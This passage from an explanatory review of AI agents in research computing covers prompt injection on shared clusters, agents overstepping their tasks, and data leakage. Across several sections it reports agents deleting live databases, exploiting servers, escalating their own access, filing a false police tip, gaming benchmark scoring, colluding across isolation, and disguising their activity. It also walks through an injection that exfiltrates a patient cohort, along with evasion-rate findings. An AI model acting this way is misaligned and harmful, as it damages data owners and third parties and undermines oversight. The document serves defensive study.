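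Li then describes five attack surfaces, the parts of a cluster where these footholds matter. Text in a shared file system can stay there until an agent reads it, long after its author has logged out. An agent that reads job logs can usually run scheduler commands too, so text injected into a log could make it use a research group's computing allocation on pointless jobs. Tools are the third surface, because users rely on software modules, build scripts and MCP servers that other people maintain, and often trust them by local convention. Information can also leak between projects, because many researchers belong to several under one account. The last surface is a group of cooperating agents, in which one might write a file, a second read protected data and a third send that data out, with each step looking harmless.

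Cross-project leakage is a little out of place in this list because it concerns where a hijacked agent can go rather than how the text reached it. Still, it is the most important surface for the student with access to a patient cohort.

### From the failed job to the patient cohort

Suppose the student's analysis compares the laboratory's cells with a reference set from a public archive, and the program prints the reference set's description in its log. Somebody has added a paragraph to that description that reads like technical support advice. It recommends that anyone investigating a missing sample sheet compare it with other projects' sample tables and save the first rows of each table in a report in the cluster's shared scratch space.

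The agent reads the real error and the advice a few lines away. It searches the project folders that the account can open and finds the cohort's sample table. Reading the table already breaches the data-use agreement, because its rows go to the model's provider. The agent then writes its "diagnostic report" to the scratch space, where other users of the cluster can open it. It also finds the student's own sample sheet, corrects the path and proposes a new job, which the student approves and which runs successfully.

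The attacker needs an account on the cluster to collect the report. An outsider would gain nothing from the rows sent to the model's provider and would have to make the agent upload them elsewhere, which is easier to notice.

| Control | What it would record | Why it would raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Login** | A valid session under the student's name | The student did start the agent |
| **File permissions** | With auditing switched on, that the account opened the cohort's table and wrote a file to scratch | The account belongs to the group that may read the cohort |
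| **Scheduler accounting** | One failed job and one corrected job | The student wanted both, and reading a file needs no job |
| **Network monitoring** | Encrypted traffic to the model's provider | Every step of the legitimate task produces the same traffic |

No row records what the student asked for. A cluster stores who may read a folder, but it has no place to record that today's task was to repair one job. The agent's own log would contain more, perhaps including the poisoned paragraph, but Li observes that a list of actions doesn't show whether the user's request or the injected text led to them.

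### How often current agents give in

Li's paper is a threat analysis and contains no model tests or success rates. Li was planning a benchmark called TaskBound, which would give agents realistic cluster tasks, each with an explicit policy, and automatically check whether they followed it. TaskBound had no published results by early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from related settings.

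The closest test is LogJack. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud-computing logs and error reports and asked eight models to investigate. Shah ran each attack five times on each model and intercepted the models' commands before they could do damage. When the models had permission to fix problems, the first dangerous command was an exact copy of the attacker's in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B).

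Attacks worked best when they looked routine. GPT-4o did not follow a log entry containing the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in any of five runs, but followed one that cited a made-up operating procedure in all five. When Mistral's Devstral 2 ran an injected command, its stated reason was that the logs documented the fix. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

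Shah also tried adding an instruction to report findings without making any fixes. Llama still ran the attacker's command in 30.0% of runs, but no other model exceeded 1.9%. The instruction is easy to add, and scientists should include it when they only want a diagnosis. It would probably protect the cohort less well than it protected Shah's servers, because opening another project's sample table looks like investigation rather than a fix.

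*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test, giving 19 models a command line and 40 tasks, with harmful instructions planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. They succeeded more often against GPT-5, which still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would rarely have noticed anything wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending cap cut its runs short.

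Whether an attack worked depended heavily on the framework. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in their bare command-line setup, using the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 22.4% worked again. A laboratory that builds its own simple agent may therefore be at more risk than one that uses the same model in a mature product.

Developers report much lower success rates for prompt injection attacks on their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. OpenAI's results come from a different test. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection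 Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those arriving through outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | Debugging from logs, with permission to fix problems | Llama 3.3 70B 86.2%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8%; GPT-4o 52.5%; Claude Opus 4.6 8.8%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 0% |
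| Nguyen and colleagues | Command-line tasks with poisoned files and output | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 41.9%; GPT-5 26.3%; GPT-5.4 12.6%; Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4% |
| Gray Swan, as published by Anthropic | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%; Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%; Claude Fable 5 2.8%; Claude Opus 5 2.0% |
| OpenAI, as reported by Cross | Outside content | GPT-6 Sol 2.9% |

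The rows aren't comparable with one another, and even a single model's rate depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With Shah's logs, the same model ran the attacker's command in 8.8% of runs, so the zero success rate in coding evidently doesn't carry over to debugging.

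The risk also depends on how many chances an attacker gets. Poisoning one student's log may give an attacker only one chance, but poisoning the README of a popular dataset gives a chance with every agent that reads it. At a 0.2% success rate per reading, 5,000 readings would produce about ten hijacked agents.

Benchmarks may also overstate a model's security because they contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Opus 5. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time, even with Claude Code's automatic safeguards on. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Gemini 4, though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks. The newest models are clearly much harder to hijack than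 those of a year ago, but nobody has shown that they can withstand a determined attacker.

Benchmarks usually count an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, according to NIST, the US standards agency. *AgentAntibody* (2026) argues that most tests therefore look for an agent that abandons its goal, and miss injected requests that fit the goal but cross a private boundary, such as who belongs to a project. This gap matters in the student's case because comparing sample tables closely fits the goal of finding a missing sample sheet. The security vendor Reco describes a similar failure in its own testing. A note in a sales record contained an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. Claude Fable 5 ran the query and presented it as a helpful check, despite standing instructions never to obey text in a record. This single case doesn't show how often such failures happen,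 but low hijacking rates on the standard tests don't rule them out.

### Whether account security is enough

A cluster administrator might reply that none of this is new. The agent can't do anything the student couldn't do, and if a debugging session shouldn't reach the cohort, the account has too many permissions. Responsibility is also clear. The *AI agent guide* for users of the LUMI supercomputer warns that every command an agent runs executes under the user's personal account and that the user is always responsible for it.

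Permissions do keep the agent out of every folder that the student can't open, and a separate account for each project would have protected the cohort. Li accepts that existing controls reduce the risk. But the student has a legitimate need for both projects, and permissions are set for people and groups rather than for individual tasks. Pointing the agent at a single folder isn't a reliable substitute. *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing's guidance for a university cluster in Finland, warns that choosing a project directory doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of the user's home directory. Holding the student responsible afterwards doesn't keep the patients' records private.

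Monitoring is a better answer, and some evidence supports it. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li et al.) staged four attacks and compared ways of detecting them.

Network leak prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and a tool that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none. So existing tools can catch some attacks, but they depend on somebody having listed the sensitive folders and forbidden hosts beforehand. An alarm on the cohort's folder would also go off whenever the student did legitimate work there. Li and colleagues scripted the attacks, so their results concern detection and don't show how often a model would be hijacked.

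Looking for unusual behaviour is especially hard because agents normally behave in ways that are unusual by human standards. On Harvard's cluster, Zheng and colleagues found that agents issued commands at 20.8 times the human rate and searched through whole directory trees about 7.9 times as often per user. A hijacked agent looking through project folders would be hard to tell apart from a normal one. Agents and people also share accounts there, so the researchers had to infer who had issued each command by checking which program launched it.

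### When the task has no fixed scope

AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built, caught all four attacks by comparing each agent's actions with a list of what its task allowed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a newer training method based on a similar idea, which teaches small models to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one of the models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who had around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of a set of tasks chosen because they were vulnerable.

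Both approaches depend on a clear definition of the task, which research often lacks. The request "Find out why my job failed" names no files, and almost any search could be relevant to it. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent working on a cluster chooses its steps as results come in, without a complete plan at the start. Li leaves open how a user should specify the scope of exploratory work. If the scope is too narrow, the agent can't follow a truthful note that the sample sheet has moved, and if it is too wide, the agent can access the cohort again.

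*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents use relevant details they come across and ignore irrelevant instructions. The team removed a necessary detail from the instructions for command-line tasks and put it where the agent would naturally find it, beside an irrelevant instruction. They scored each agent by multiplying how often it solved the task after seeing the useful detail by how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the first measure and 27% on the second, or 23% overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro 9%. The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so these scores reflect judgement about relevance and not resistance to theft. When the team added six defences against prompt injection, suppressing the irrelevant instructions often suppressed the useful details too.

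A partial solution is to define the scope by what it excludes. The student can't list in advance every file the investigation will need, but can immediately rule out the patient cohort. Exclusions protect the data whose loss would be hardest to repair while leaving the agent free to explore, provided that something more reliable than the agent's own judgement enforces them.

Exclusions don't help against an attack that works through files the agent is supposed to open. A poisoned log might lead the agent to loosen a quality filter, so that damaged cells count as healthy ones and the student gets a finished analysis with the wrong answer. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes attackers who need no injected command, because a misleading README or data-loading script can be enough to steer an AI system's analysis.

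## When agents exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can do damage while trying to finish its job even if its skills are safe and its input files contain nothing malicious. Suppose the student's agent has found the sample sheet and resubmitted the analysis, but the new job fails because the laboratory's storage is full. The student has gone home, leaving instructions to finish the job by morning. The agent could stop and leave a note. It could also delete some large folders that look old, or use a key saved in the home directory to run the job under another project's account. If a public archive denies its request for a reference file the job needs, the agent could probe the archive's server for another way in.

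Everything on that list except the note would be an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the task scope that nobody with authority approved. Deleting the folders would probably result from a mistake about what they contain. Using the key would bypass a limit someone had set, and probing the archive would affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

### How an ordinary goal leads to overreach

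After an error, the agent's loop continues with the request to finish the job still in the context, so the model usually tries something else. If the error is "permission denied", the model can't tell from the message whether somebody is protecting the folder or forgot to share it, and both are common on research clusters. A student would ask a colleague, but an agent working overnight has nobody to ask and can try another approach within seconds.

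*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes tests in which agents did office work on a network built for a fictional firm. In one test, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The date appeared only in a restricted report on the firm's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to a second agent, which had a command line and an ordinary login. The second agent tried to open the report, failed, and correctly replied that it lacked access. But the lead agent's instructions told it not to take no for an answer and to have obstacles worked around creatively. It sent the second agent back with increasingly urgent orders, including a made-up claim that the board was furious. The second agent then found a weakness in the wiki, gave itself administrator access and fetched the report.

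Nobody had mentioned security in the instructions, and no attacker was involved. Irregular attributes the result to a combination of unrestricted tools, instructions that encourage initiative, error messages that draw attention to security, and agents that prompt each other to keep going. The company doesn't report how often it happened, and it set up both the wiki and the agents, so the test shows only that this can happen.

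Agents can exceed their task more easily when they have access to credentials. In another of the company's tests, an agent on a backup server had instructions not to accept errors for any reason. When antivirus software blocked a download, the agent searched nearby files, found an administrator's password in an unrelated script and used it to turn off the antivirus. This isn't purely a case of overreach, because the person who requested the download was malicious, but they hadn't asked the agent to interfere with the antivirus. The agent was more likely to refuse than to do this.

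Scientists create most of these conditions without thinking about it. A research agent usually has access to a command line and saved keys, and it is natural to tell it to "keep going until it works" before leaving it to run overnight.

### Deleting the wrong data

The best-known accidents come from small software businesses. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also permitted deletion. The agent had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect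 only the test environment. The hosting company, Railway, stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so these were deleted too, and the newest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, lost a live database in a different way in early 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a stored inventory of what exists. The inventory was on an old computer, and without it the agent began building duplicates of systems that were already running. Grigorev asked it to remove the duplicates. The agent loaded the old inventory, which listed the school's real systems, and ran the command to remove everything on it. Two and a half years of students' coursework disappeared, along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that customers can't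 normally see and restored it about a day later. Grigorev accepted much of the blame for relying too heavily on the agent.

Crane's agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, while Grigorev's stayed within its access but was wrong about what it was deleting. Tighter credentials would have prevented the loss at PocketOS but might not have prevented the one at the school. In both cases, the agent mistook real systems for disposable ones. This mistake is easy to make in a laboratory, where a folder called "test2_old" may hold the only copy of the data behind a published figure. Both businesses recovered their data only because a hosting company happened to have a copy, but many computing centres don't back up scratch storage.

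As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of an agent causing a loss of research data that is as thorough as these two. Such losses may be rare, but laboratories also have less reason than a software founder to publish an embarrassing mistake. Automation without AI has destroyed research data, however. In December 2021, a faulty backup script deleted about 77 terabytes of files from the storage of Kyoto University's supercomputer.

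Tests suggest that destructive actions by models are becoming less common but have not disappeared. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from coding tasks in which the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview went on to act destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. Writing the beginning of a response may well push the model towards a bad action, so these figures are probably much higher than the rates in normal work. Both models are also several months old.

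### Working around a restriction

Anthropic uses "persistence" for cases in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In October, Anthropic published a collection of such cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company describes their real-world impact as minimal.

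Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case that could easily have happened in a laboratory. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run its own commands there and completed the calculations. A scientist who received the output would have seen a finished analysis, but anyone at the university who checked would have seen an intrusion from the scientist's address.

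Another case arose in everyday work rather than an evaluation. A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5, which needed data from a state agency that charges for database access. The model obtained the data without paying. The case is less clear-cut because the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor the means to do the same. Many scientists have collected data from websites in ways the owners didn't intend, but they chose to take the risk, whereas here the agent made that choice for the researcher.

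Agents from OpenAI seem to have behaved similarly on routine requests for information. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports findings by Transluce, an AI oversight lab. In May 2026, agents trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library failed with normal requests, then sent seven that tested the site for security flaws. Agents looking for American education statistics ran into errors, then sent twelve more requests that tried various attacks. Transluce found no sign that either attempt succeeded. In June, agents looking for Australian pharmaceutical data ran into a barrier against automated visitors, moved to a server that was not meant for the public and downloaded a file that was also available to the public.

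In a fourth case, the Australian government confirmed that an OpenAI model, which was in training and researching public medicine, had reached non-public files on a service that publishes Medicare statistics. The service holds no individual medical records. Transluce worked from public traces of the agents' requests, not their transcripts, so some of the attributions to OpenAI are inferences. OpenAI has acknowledged part of the activity.

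Agents sometimes break a rule to help one another. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents apparently had to look things up on the web within a time limit, with permission to read websites but not to write to them. They found a way to write on an old, nearly abandoned German wiki and used it to pool their answers. The investigators could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, and don't know whether this happened in training or in a test.

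In these tasks, the agents were asked to find a photograph, some statistics or the answer to a question, not to hack.

### Acting on people outside

Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false report with the police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had told the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which collected tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the form, posing as a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake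 murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September and informed the police on 7 October.

Agents showed far more serious behaviour in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked agents to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to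 look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. The 9 in 43 can't be treated as a rate, even for this test, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

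OpenAI had a similar experience in July, when it ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could use a message board to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

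The agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work, so they could get a pass on tasks they couldn't do. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, to help the group. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. It also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

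Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a faulty set-up gave them one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, which nearly every computational scientist uses to install tools, and 15 systems installed the package.

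Of these cases, the one from Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, is the hardest to explain as a result of testing agents on hacking. In October 2026 the company asked agents to retrieve the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems didn't exist, and the agents had orders never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the model, which Trajectory Labs identified as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had its built-in protections on. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' credentials and evaluation records. When Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for them to write to its staff, the agents sent 487 messages in three hours, sometimes posing as Epoch AI employees.

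Trajectory Labs moved the tests to a copy of the website, but some agents realised this and returned to the real one. In later runs without a network connection, agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their access, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* adds that the company admits it should have asked Epoch AI for permission first and had too few protections.

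### Did the agents go rogue?

Headline writers often use the word "rogue", as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an article about the British tests. The word suggests that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and some of the evidence supports that. Nobody told the agents in those tests to invent identities or deceive a maintainer, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acknowledged in their reasoning that they shouldn't.

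The opposite reading is that the agents did what people asked, and that the people who designed the tests were careless. AISI says its agent took these actions to solve the challenge it had been set. The institute had asked for hacking, removed the filters and allowed internet access, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of its prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. Trajectory Labs asked for something impossible and forbade the agents to give up.

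In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Its researchers showed individual pieces of output from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran the task from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous, which a simple misunderstanding can't explain.

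Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal other than completing the exercise. "Rogue" therefore seems the wrong word for its cases, but the models were not fully obedient either, because they gave too little weight to the limits around the goal. This is hardly reassuring for a laboratory, since every request gives an agent a goal and very few spell out the limits.

Clearer limits would help more with some models than others. When the same researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Newer models also do better, though their rate of harmful actions is still unacceptably high. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

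### What the incidents imply for ordinary research

Most of the tests used very hard or impossible tasks, and several removed protections that scientists normally have, so none of these numbers measures how often agents exceed their task in daily scientific work.

| Incident | Task | Could the agent finish it within the rules? | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Break into a simulated network | Yes, but some prompts wrongly implied otherwise | Cyber filters off; internet open on purpose |
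| METR on OpenAI's agents | Attack software through a specified flaw | Often not, by accident | Separation between agents failed |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Retrieve a secret from a fictional target | Not in every case | Cyber filters off; internet open by mistake |
| TecnoAndroid on Trajectory Labs | Find answers to problems that don't exist | No, by design | Model's own protections on; real website within reach |
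| Irregular's wiki test | Find a date in a restricted report | No | Ordinary login, but a flawed wiki |
| Mint on Transluce's findings | Retrieve a photograph or statistics | Not with normal requests | Not known |

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking exercises unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Similarly, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses).

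That is a low rate per response, but an agent may produce 100 responses in one task. If it circumvented restrictions in exactly 0.01% of responses, with the cases spread evenly, it would do so about once every 100 tasks. A research group that gave its agents 1,000 such tasks a year would have about ten cases. The true number could be far lower, because 0.01% is a ceiling, and many of the cases would presumably be trivial. However, the measured rate excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

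The unusual conditions of the tests can also arise in scientific work. Researchers often ask for impossible things, usually without knowing it. The sample sheet may no longer exist, the archive may have withdrawn the dataset, or the effect the analysis is supposed to find may not be real. An agent can't easily distinguish an impossible task from a hard one, and AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Scientists also tell agents to keep trying, because an agent left running overnight is of little use if it stops at the first error.

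Research agents can also focus on how their work is scored, as the OpenAI agents did. When a scientist tells an agent to adjust a pipeline until the data pass a quality check, that check becomes the agent's scorer. The agent could pass by loosening the check, and unlike an attack on Hugging Face, this would happen entirely inside the scientist's own folder.

The lack of reported incidents in laboratories is weak evidence that they don't happen. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip in its own records. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities about the Medicare statistics service twelve weeks after the event. AISI noticed its incident because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving its systems. A university group has no comparable staff watching its agents, and an agent that read another project's files on the same cluster would produce no unusual traffic.

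Telling the agent what to do when it gets stuck, instead of only telling it to succeed, is a sensible and easy precaution against overreach. An instruction to stop gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. The student could ask for a note if the disk is full, and accept that the analysis may not be ready by morning. But such instructions don't replace limits that the agent can't change. Irregular warns that they aren't foolproof, and in another of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

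## How research data and credentials leave the laboratory

An agent usually sends data out of the laboratory as it works, because the model runs on the provider's computers and needs the data in its context. This happens even when no skill is malicious and the agent does what the scientist asked. Data can also reach database operators, search companies, cloud services, other users of a cluster and anyone who reads a public code repository. Attackers can exploit these routes, but nearly all of them can expose data without an attack.

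| Route | What may leave | Who may receive it | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model context** | File contents, command output, images | The model's provider | No, it happens with every request |
| **Web searches and connectors** | Search terms, unpublished sequences | Search companies, database operators | No |
| **Outside computing services** | Scripts and input files | The company that runs the job | No |
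| **Package installation** | Package names; in the worst case, any file the package can read | The package registry; a malicious author | Only for the files |
| **Code hosting** | Code, with any data or keys left in it | Anyone who can read the repository | No, a mistake is enough |
| **Shared logs and temporary folders** | Error messages, rows of data, keys | Other users of the machine | No |
| **Memory and saved results** | Facts and outputs from earlier sessions | The provider, through a later session | No |
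| **Skills that handle keys** | The user's keys, or the author's | The provider; anyone who installs the skill | No, a careless author is enough |

### What the model provider receives

Claude Science is a useful example because Anthropic documents its data flows in detail. The app works on files where they are, and Anthropic doesn't host them, so a large dataset can stay on the student's laptop for an entire project. But Anthropic receives any part of a file that the agent reads to answer a request, and the output of any code the agent runs.

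How much data leaves the laboratory depends on small choices by the agent. If it writes a script that averages gene activity over 50,000 cells and prints the result, Anthropic receives the script and a few numbers. If it first prints twenty rows of the table to check the format, which is good programming practice, Anthropic receives those rows too. The scientist sees a line of code in both cases and can easily miss the difference.

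Anthropic also receives any image the agent looks at, so a chart of unpublished results leaves the laboratory just as a table does. Dictated instructions go to Anthropic's speech service. If that service is unavailable and the app is open in a browser such as Chrome or Edge, the app uses the browser's own speech recognition, which sends the recording to the browser's vendor instead.

### How long Anthropic keeps it

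Retention terms depend on who pays for the subscription. On the Team and Enterprise plans, which institutions buy, Anthropic keeps requests as logs under its commercial retention policy. Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days for software that calls its models directly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, so that the company can detect misuse that appears only across many requests. Anthropic can keep content longer if its automated safety systems flag it or the law requires it. Biologists may encounter this exception more often than most customers because the extra safeguards on some of these models focus on cybersecurity and biology.

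On the Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy, the retention period starts later, when the user deletes a conversation. Anthropic then removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?* The user's privacy settings determine whether Anthropic may train models on the content, whereas under the commercial terms it may not do so unless the institution agrees. A student who signs in with a personal subscription puts the university's data under the consumer terms, perhaps without realising that there are two sets of terms.

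Anthropic's staff can read the logs only for a specific reason, such as a safety flag or a legal obligation, and the company records each access. It gives some customers records of such access, but those records don't cover Claude Science.

If the student's agent reads the first rows of the patient table, each later request contains those rows again unless the app has trimmed them from the conversation. The 30 days therefore run from the last request that contains them. A university with an enterprise account can also unintentionally make this period much longer if it has Anthropic store transcripts of its members' sessions for auditing, because the default period for these is six years.

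### Databases, search engines and rented computers

Even a read-only connector shows the database's operator what a laboratory is looking for. For example, a search for proteins similar to an unpublished sequence must include that sequence. Web searches go through Anthropic to an outside search company, and institutions have no setting to turn them off. A morning's queries about one gene, one disease and one drug could reveal most of a grant proposal, even if each query reveals little on its own.

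Scientists also use outside services because their own machines are too slow. Claude Science can send work to the user's own remote machines, to Modal (a company that rents out computing power) and to endpoints for specialised scientific models. The data go straight to these services, where Anthropic's encryption keys don't protect them, and the laboratory has to check each company's terms separately. The user sets up the connection once, perhaps to predict the structure of a published protein, and may not reconsider it when a later protein is confidential.

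An agent with unrestricted internet access can also send data out in more casual ways, such as pasting a long error log into a public text-sharing site so that a colleague can see it. The sandbox in Claude Science always blocks a built-in list of such destinations, including anonymous upload sites and chat addresses that accept messages without an account. The block covers only code that runs inside the sandbox, so it does not apply to jobs on the cluster.

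Installing a package normally sends out little more than the package's name. But Anthropic includes GitHub among Claude Science's package sources, so the agent can also use git push, the command that sends a folder's recorded contents to a repository. Individual users can't turn off access to the package sources, although an institution can turn off GitHub. Pushing needs a GitHub credential, but many scientists have one saved, and an attacker's injected instructions could supply another. Even without an attacker, the agent could publish an analysis folder that happens to contain a table of patients.

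### What one session leaves for the next

Claude Science can save short facts about the user, their projects and their files, and recall them in later sessions. It stores these facts on the user's computer, but Anthropic receives any fact that a session recalls, as part of that conversation. For example, the agent might save a note that a folder holds the cohort's sample table and that one column gives HIV status. The note would help the next time the student worked on the cohort, but the agent might also recall it while looking for the missing sample sheet. Users can read and delete the saved facts, and can turn memory off for a single session.

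Saved results contain more detail than memory does, and code in one session can read every project's saved results without asking permission, because they are in the app's own folders. Some of these results may include parts of old conversations. On a Mac, the code can also open other sessions' working folders. An agent searching for a sample sheet could therefore find patient records that the student analysed on the laptop last spring and send them to Anthropic again. Anthropic warns that the sandbox's limits on reading aren't a guarantee and that users shouldn't rely on them alone to protect sensitive files.

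On a cluster, other people may also see the traces, because research groups often keep job logs in folders that all their members can read. An error message in these logs may include the row of data that caused the error. The agent also often prints things to check them, which makes the logs longer and more revealing than the ones the student would have produced.

### Keys in code and printed output

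Programmers often print a key or token to the screen while checking that a login works. This does little harm on their own computer. When an agent runs the same code, the framework adds the printed text to the agent's context, so the key goes to the model provider and into the saved results. An attacker who later injects an instruction doesn't need to find the key, because it is already in the agent's context.

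Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills expose credentials in this and other ways. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace skillsmp.com in February 2026. Automated searches narrowed these to 3,156 candidates, which the team ran in isolated containers with fake keys. Each key contained a unique marker, so the team could trace any leak to one skill and one run. Each candidate ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that had behaved suspiciously.

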